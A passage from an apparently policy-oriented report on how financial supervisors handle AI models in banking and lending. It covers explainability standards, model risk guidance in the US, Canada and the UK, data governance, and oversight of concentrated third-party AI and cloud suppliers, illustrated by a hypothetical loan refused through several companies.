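Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would go further and sometimes allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models, and the shortfall would have to be limited. The firm would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, stronger human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. If the model could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have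 to be ready to quickly stop using it.

Authorities are stricter about models that set regulatory capital, where an error could leave a bank with too little capital to absorb its losses. They could allow complex AI models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's models cannot bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. A higher floor for AI models would limit the damage from a model that underestimates risk, but it would also reduce the bank's reward for building a good one.

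The waiver for better-performing models is sensible for fraud detection, where a bank can often find out later whether a payment was fraudulent. It is harder to justify for lending, because a lender sees whether approved borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have. A model could therefore perform well on the available data and still refuse many good borrowers. Canada's banking regulator and the Global Risk Institute have also questioned whether complex models always predict better, and there is no reason for a waiver where they don't.

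Even if a supervisor waived the MRM standard for lending, a bank would still have to meet any legal duty to explain a refusal to the applicant.

### Judging outputs or controls instead

Some in the industry want regulators to stop focusing on explainability. One group would have them judge a model by whether its decisions are fair and lawful, regardless of how it reached them. Another would have them assess the controls around the model, such as testing, limits and monitoring. Neither approach relies on explanation techniques, which may be wrong.

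New York's financial regulator already prohibits insurers from using AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that it does not unfairly or unlawfully discriminate. Its 2024 guidelines include quantitative measures for checking the AI's outputs for such discrimination. These checks can detect patterns across thousands of customers that an explanation of a single decision would not show.

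Crisanto and colleagues point out that consumer protection rules generally require firms to give the main reasons for refusing credit or insurance. Output tests cannot supply these reasons. Suppose a credit bureau has recorded someone else's debt under an applicant's name. Even if the lender's approval rates are fair to every group and its controls all work, the applicant needs to know that the debt was the reason for the refusal to find and correct the mistake. Regulators of lending and insurance therefore need both output tests, which are better for detecting discrimination, and explanations, which are better for correcting individual errors.

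### The state of MRM guidance

The US replaced its main MRM guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, the 2011 text on which many banks had built their model controls. The other two federal banking agencies issued the same guidance. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it.

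The new guidance covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, which probably still includes machine-learning credit scores, but it does not cover language models that read applicants' documents. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and its MRM handbook, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited for the idea that explainability should suit a model's use. The two FSI papers recommend nearly the opposite, that MRM guidance address AI more explicitly. As of July, the agencies had not yet issued their planned request for public comments on banks' use of AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

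US examiners also have a separate OCC (2026) framework for evaluating how banks use "Super Intelligence", including agents, in activities such as credit decisions. It covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, extensions to model risk management, and data governance. This narrows the gap, but a bank must now look in two places to find out what examiners expect of its models.

Canada has moved in the other direction. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues listed its guideline E-23, which covers AI and machine-learning models, as a draft, but the regulator, OSFI, published the final version in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's May 2023 principles (SS1/23) list poor explainability among the factors that make a model complex. *In data we trust?* still treated them as the UK's model risk management guidance in March 2026. A bank that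 lends in all three countries therefore cannot assume that one set of model controls will satisfy every supervisor.

### Data

In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues suggested that authorities check whether their existing data rules were sufficient for AI. *In data we trust?* examines the question in more detail and finds that guidance is often "piecemeal". Authorities mostly rely on rules for model risk management (MRM) or general data management, which they did not necessarily write with AI in mind. A month after the paper appeared, the US agencies excluded generative AI from their MRM guidance, so MRM rules now provide less support in the US.

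Banks also don't always follow the rules they have. In 2013, the Basel Committee published principles on how banks should collect and report data about their risks, and expected the world's most important banks to comply by early 2016. When it reviewed 31 of them in 2023, only two fully complied with the principles. Old computer systems and manual processes were among the main reasons. This weakens the argument that existing rules cover AI, because banks that cannot reliably combine their own risk data will struggle to check what goes into a model.

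Poor data can also make a well-designed lending model unfair. *In data we trust?* cites evidence that women and older people are less willing to share personal data in return for better financial offers. A model trained on data from those who agree will have less information about everyone else. Lenders can fill gaps with synthetic data, which imitate the statistical patterns of real data, but models trained carelessly on AI-generated data become worse at predicting rare events, and defaults are fairly rare for most lenders.

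Data protection law creates further difficulties. It requires personal data to be correct, whereas a model is accurate if its predictions are right often enough. A 20% default estimate may be accurate for a thousand similar applicants, but it is unclear what would make it "correct" for one of them. It is also disputed whether such an estimate counts as new personal data about the applicant. A lender can delete a customer's record from a database, but removing what a language model has learned from that record may be very hard.

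The 2026 paper suggests that supervisors set clearer expectations for data governance, quality, security, privacy and dependence on outside suppliers. For data quality, this could mean specific measures of whether the data are accurate, complete, up to date and representative. But supervisors often have no direct authority over data protection, so they would need to work with the bodies that do. Otherwise, a bank could get different answers from its supervisor and the data protection authority.

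### Supervisors' own skills

Supervisors need many of the same skills as the firms they oversee. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that training staff to understand firms' explanations is "no trivial task", since even models that are interpretable by design can be difficult to follow. The OECD similarly found that supervisors may struggle to apply existing rules to AI. These are judgements about what supervisors need, and they do not measure how many can already assess a complex credit model.

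Banking regulators had started to raise AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for US state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them probably well below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance on model risk management becomes most relevant.

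A list of questions helps an examiner begin, but judging the answers takes more knowledge. An examiner who asks the lender in the example above why it refused the loan may receive a neat chart of SHAP values, with debt at 8 points and credit history at 4. The chart omits the counterfactuals, and the examiner has to know to ask for them. The firm may lack this knowledge too. In the 2024 UK survey, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because outside suppliers had built it.

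## Outside suppliers, concentration and new kinds of lender

The last two recommendations concern companies that financial authorities may have no power over. A few large technology firms dominate both AI services and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). Crisanto and colleagues think this concentration strengthens the case for authorities to oversee these suppliers directly, where the law allows it. They also suggest authorities look for gaps in their rules on new kinds of lender and on arrangements where several companies share the work of making one loan.

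### How much firms depend on suppliers

Third-party AI means AI models or services that a financial firm gets from an outside supplier. The supplier may sell the firm a model to customise, process data for the firm's own models, or send it a finished output such as a risk score. Crisanto and colleagues found no authoritative data on how common this is, so they combined several surveys. In a 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents from businesses in 87 jurisdictions, 78% used third-party models and 53% used only third-party models. That survey covered many industries, so it is only a rough guide to banks. A 2020 survey of small and mid-sized US financial institutions is more relevant to lending. Of those surveyed, 20% had no credit-modelling staff and left the work to a supplier.

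The UK has better data, because the Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers. The three largest suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

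Dependence on outside suppliers had grown by the next survey, in October 2026. The figures below come from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of the systems firms rated most important | 35% | 53% |
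| Most important systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Firms with a high or severe concern about critical third-party dependencies | – | 40%, rising to 63% within three years |

The most important systems were a smaller share of the total in 2026, but there were more of them. If the two surveys had covered the same firms, the number of important systems from suppliers would have risen by at least half (53 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.5). But the regulators warn against comparing the surveys directly, because the respondents and the scope changed. Of the 196 firms that replied in 2026, only 105 completed the full survey.

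In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of their own AI systems, but only 24% reported the same for third-party systems, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. This creates concentration risk, because many firms depend on the same few suppliers. The 2024 figures made the market for models look less concentrated than the market for cloud services, but they may understate the risk, since banks that buy models from different vendors may all depend on one cloud company to run them.

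### Supervising suppliers through their customers

Most authorities oversee suppliers indirectly, by supervising the bank or insurer and expecting it to manage its suppliers. The board stays accountable for any model the firm buys, so the firm must validate it to the same standard as its own models. The firm needs the supplier's help to do this, and regulators expect the contract to secure it. The supplier should show that the model suits the firm's purpose, hand over test results, state the model's assumptions and limits, and keep monitoring its performance. In some jurisdictions, contracts also give the supervisor a right to audit the supplier.

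This arrangement works less well when the supplier keeps the code and other details secret. Suppliers have a fair reason for secrecy, since disclosure could give away their intellectual property and discourage them from developing new models. The bank then has to rely more on varying the inputs (sensitivity analysis) and comparing the output with another model's (benchmarking). Crisanto and colleagues attribute this fallback to the 2011 US model risk guidance, which US agencies have since replaced.

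Both methods miss some errors. A model with 20 inputs, each of which can be low, medium or high, has about 3.5 billion possible combinations (3²⁰), so a bank can test only a tiny fraction of them. If it concentrates on the combinations common among its customers, it will learn least about unusual applicants, whom the model is probably more likely to misjudge. Benchmarking helps little if both models were trained on similar data, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

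Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. Some insurers have noted that the large cloud and AI providers have a lot of it, and a small insurer will struggle to get audit rights that these providers do not want to grant.

Even perfect contracts would not deal with the risk of many banks relying on the same supplier, because no bank can see how many others use its own. Take 100 banks whose suppliers each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If every bank has a different supplier, one bank goes down in an average year and its customers can turn to the other 99. If all of them share one supplier, all 100 go down together about once a century. Each bank faces the same 1% risk in both cases, so its own risk assessment would look the same. Only an authority with data on the whole sector can tell the two situations apart.

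Few authorities have such data. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) drew on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It found that their monitoring was still at an early stage. Many asked firms about their use of third-party AI, but only a few asked how important each application was or analysed concentration in the supply chain. Participation was usually voluntary for firms, and most authorities collected the data only occasionally.

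Authorities need to know how much firms depend on each supplier, as well as how many suppliers there are. A bank could manage for a week without a tool that summarises meetings, but if its fraud detection failed it would have to block payments or let fraud through. The Financial Stability Board therefore suggested indicators of how critical a service is, how concentrated its supply is, how easily firms could replace it, and whether its failure would affect the whole financial system. It also encouraged authorities in the same country to share more data with each other.

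The paper's case study on generative AI found little use in critical functions so far, though firms were exploring new uses. New companies were releasing open-weight models, whose parameters others can download. This could reduce banks' dependence on suppliers, since a bank could keep running such a model even if its developer closed. But large technology firms were increasingly selling both models and the computing infrastructure to run them, which could increase dependence. A bank that downloads a free model may still have to rent computers from one of these firms.

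### The proposal to split responsibility

Technology firms that sell AI services want regulators to divide responsibility according to what each party controls, as cloud companies and their customers already do. The supplier would document the general-purpose model on which the bank's version is built, and the bank would be responsible for how it deploys and retrains the model.

Crisanto and colleagues think this could be enough to check reliability, since a bank can compare the model's predictions with the results of its own lending. This is a little optimistic, because those results leave out the applicants the bank refused. Their main objection is that the bank may be unable to explain a decision to the customer if it depends largely on the base model.

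For example, a bank might retrain a vendor's model on 50,000 of its own loans and document every step. If the base model had already learned from other data to associate taxi drivers with late payment, the bank could meet all its obligations under the split and still not know why the model rejected a taxi driver. The driver would probably still blame the bank. Regulators could make the vendor disclose the factors under its control, but they would then have to identify the vendor and supervise it. The split is a sensible way to divide documentation between the two companies, but it does not settle which of them must explain the rejection to the customer.

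### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

Under direct oversight, an authority supervises the supplier itself. The EU does this through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). By July 2026, regulators had designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under the act, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight: the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. None of the eight mainly develops AI models.

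DORA puts one of the three European Supervisory Authorities in charge of overseeing each designated supplier. That authority can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. It can penalise a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but it cannot force it to follow recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier.

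The UK regime grew out of a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that reliance on a small number of providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the legal framework in 2023, but the first designations of critical third parties did not take effect until 13 July 2026. They covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

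The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. The regulators can gather information and make and enforce rules for the suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that the regulators can require incident reports, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts and tests of how a supplier would cope with specific disruptions. A supplier must also keep the firms that rely on it informed during a major incident. Those firms are still responsible for their own due diligence and contingency plans.

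As of mid-November 2026, the UK list also had no stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though it included large cloud companies. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. A model that a bank rents through Google Cloud might come under the regime if regulators treat it as part of a critical service, but a model bought directly from OpenAI would not.

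The omission was easier to defend when firms kept generative AI away from critical work. Suppliers now provide more than half of the most important AI systems at the UK firms surveyed, so regulators at least need to know which developers are behind them. A group that the Bank of England and the FCA set up with industry is studying concentration among model providers, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The government has also sought wider powers. In October it proposed a clause for a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Those powers would belong to the government and would not necessarily help financial supervisors.

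Designating AI developers would still solve only part of the problem, because the UK regime covers the resilience of a service, not the quality of its decisions. A supplier could pass every resilience test even if its credit model wrongly rejected every taxi driver who applied.

### One loan, four companies

In a hypothetical case, a customer picks out a €900 sofa in a shopping app and applies there to pay in instalments. The app passes the application to a bank, which decides using an AI vendor's model. The vendor runs the model on a cloud company's computers. The bank refuses the loan.

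This is a form of Banking-as-a-Service (BaaS), in which a bank offers its products through another company's app or website. The bank gets customers it could not otherwise reach. The app becomes more useful to shoppers and stays outside the regulatory perimeter, the set of companies that financial authorities regulate. The bank usually makes the credit decision, but the customer deals with the app.

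| Company | Explaining the refusal | Answering for an outage | Can a financial authority reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app | The customer will probably ask it first, but it may not know the reasons | It has to deal with annoyed customers | Often not, though some countries license firms that introduce borrowers to lenders |
| Bank | It made the decision, so it normally owes the customer the main reasons | It answers to its supervisor and needs a backup plan | Yes |
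| AI vendor | It may hold details of the model that the bank lacks | It answers to the bank under their contract | Usually only through the bank |
| Cloud company | It has no part in the decision | It answers to the vendor, and also to regulators if they oversee it as a critical supplier | Directly if designated, but only on resilience |

Crisanto and colleagues say it is unclear who should ensure that customers get an explanation in such arrangements, especially when a third party supplies the model. The bank is the best candidate because it is the only one of the four that both makes the decision and answers fully to a financial authority. An authority could bar banks from lending with models whose refusals they cannot explain, whoever built the model and whoever owns the app. Vendors would then have to share enough information or lose all their bank customers at once, which is more pressure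 than any single bank could apply. The rule would be hardest on small lenders that have no modelling staff.

The outage is harder to deal with because the vendor chose the cloud company, so the bank in this example has no contract with it. The bank may not even know which cloud company the vendor uses, and its audit rights, if it has any, may cover only the vendor. Direct oversight helps because a regulator can question a designated cloud company without going through the bank and the vendor.

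BaaS also exposes the bank to its partner's choices. If the app starts sending its shoppers to another lender, the bank could quickly lose much of its new business. Crisanto and colleagues list this loss of control over customers as a strategic risk of such partnerships and warn that it could leave a bank short of cash.

The regulatory perimeter matters more if the lender isn't a bank. Technology companies that lend online often judge applicants on alternative data (information outside the usual credit records) and are reportedly more established users of AI models than banks. They may also face different rules. Different prudential rules can be reasonable, since a lender that takes no deposits can fail without any depositor losing their savings. But taking no deposits is a poor reason for weaker protection of applicants, because a wrongful refusal does them the same harm whoever the lender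 is. In the US, banks and other lenders must already give reasons for refusing credit.

Large technology companies complicate this further because one company could fill several of the four roles. It might lend to shoppers while supplying AI and cloud services to the banks it competes with. In insurance, such companies sell policies through their own platforms and also provide computing or data to insurers. Supervisors of lenders and supervisors of critical suppliers would each see only part of the business, so they would have to share information to understand how much the financial system depends on the company as a whole.
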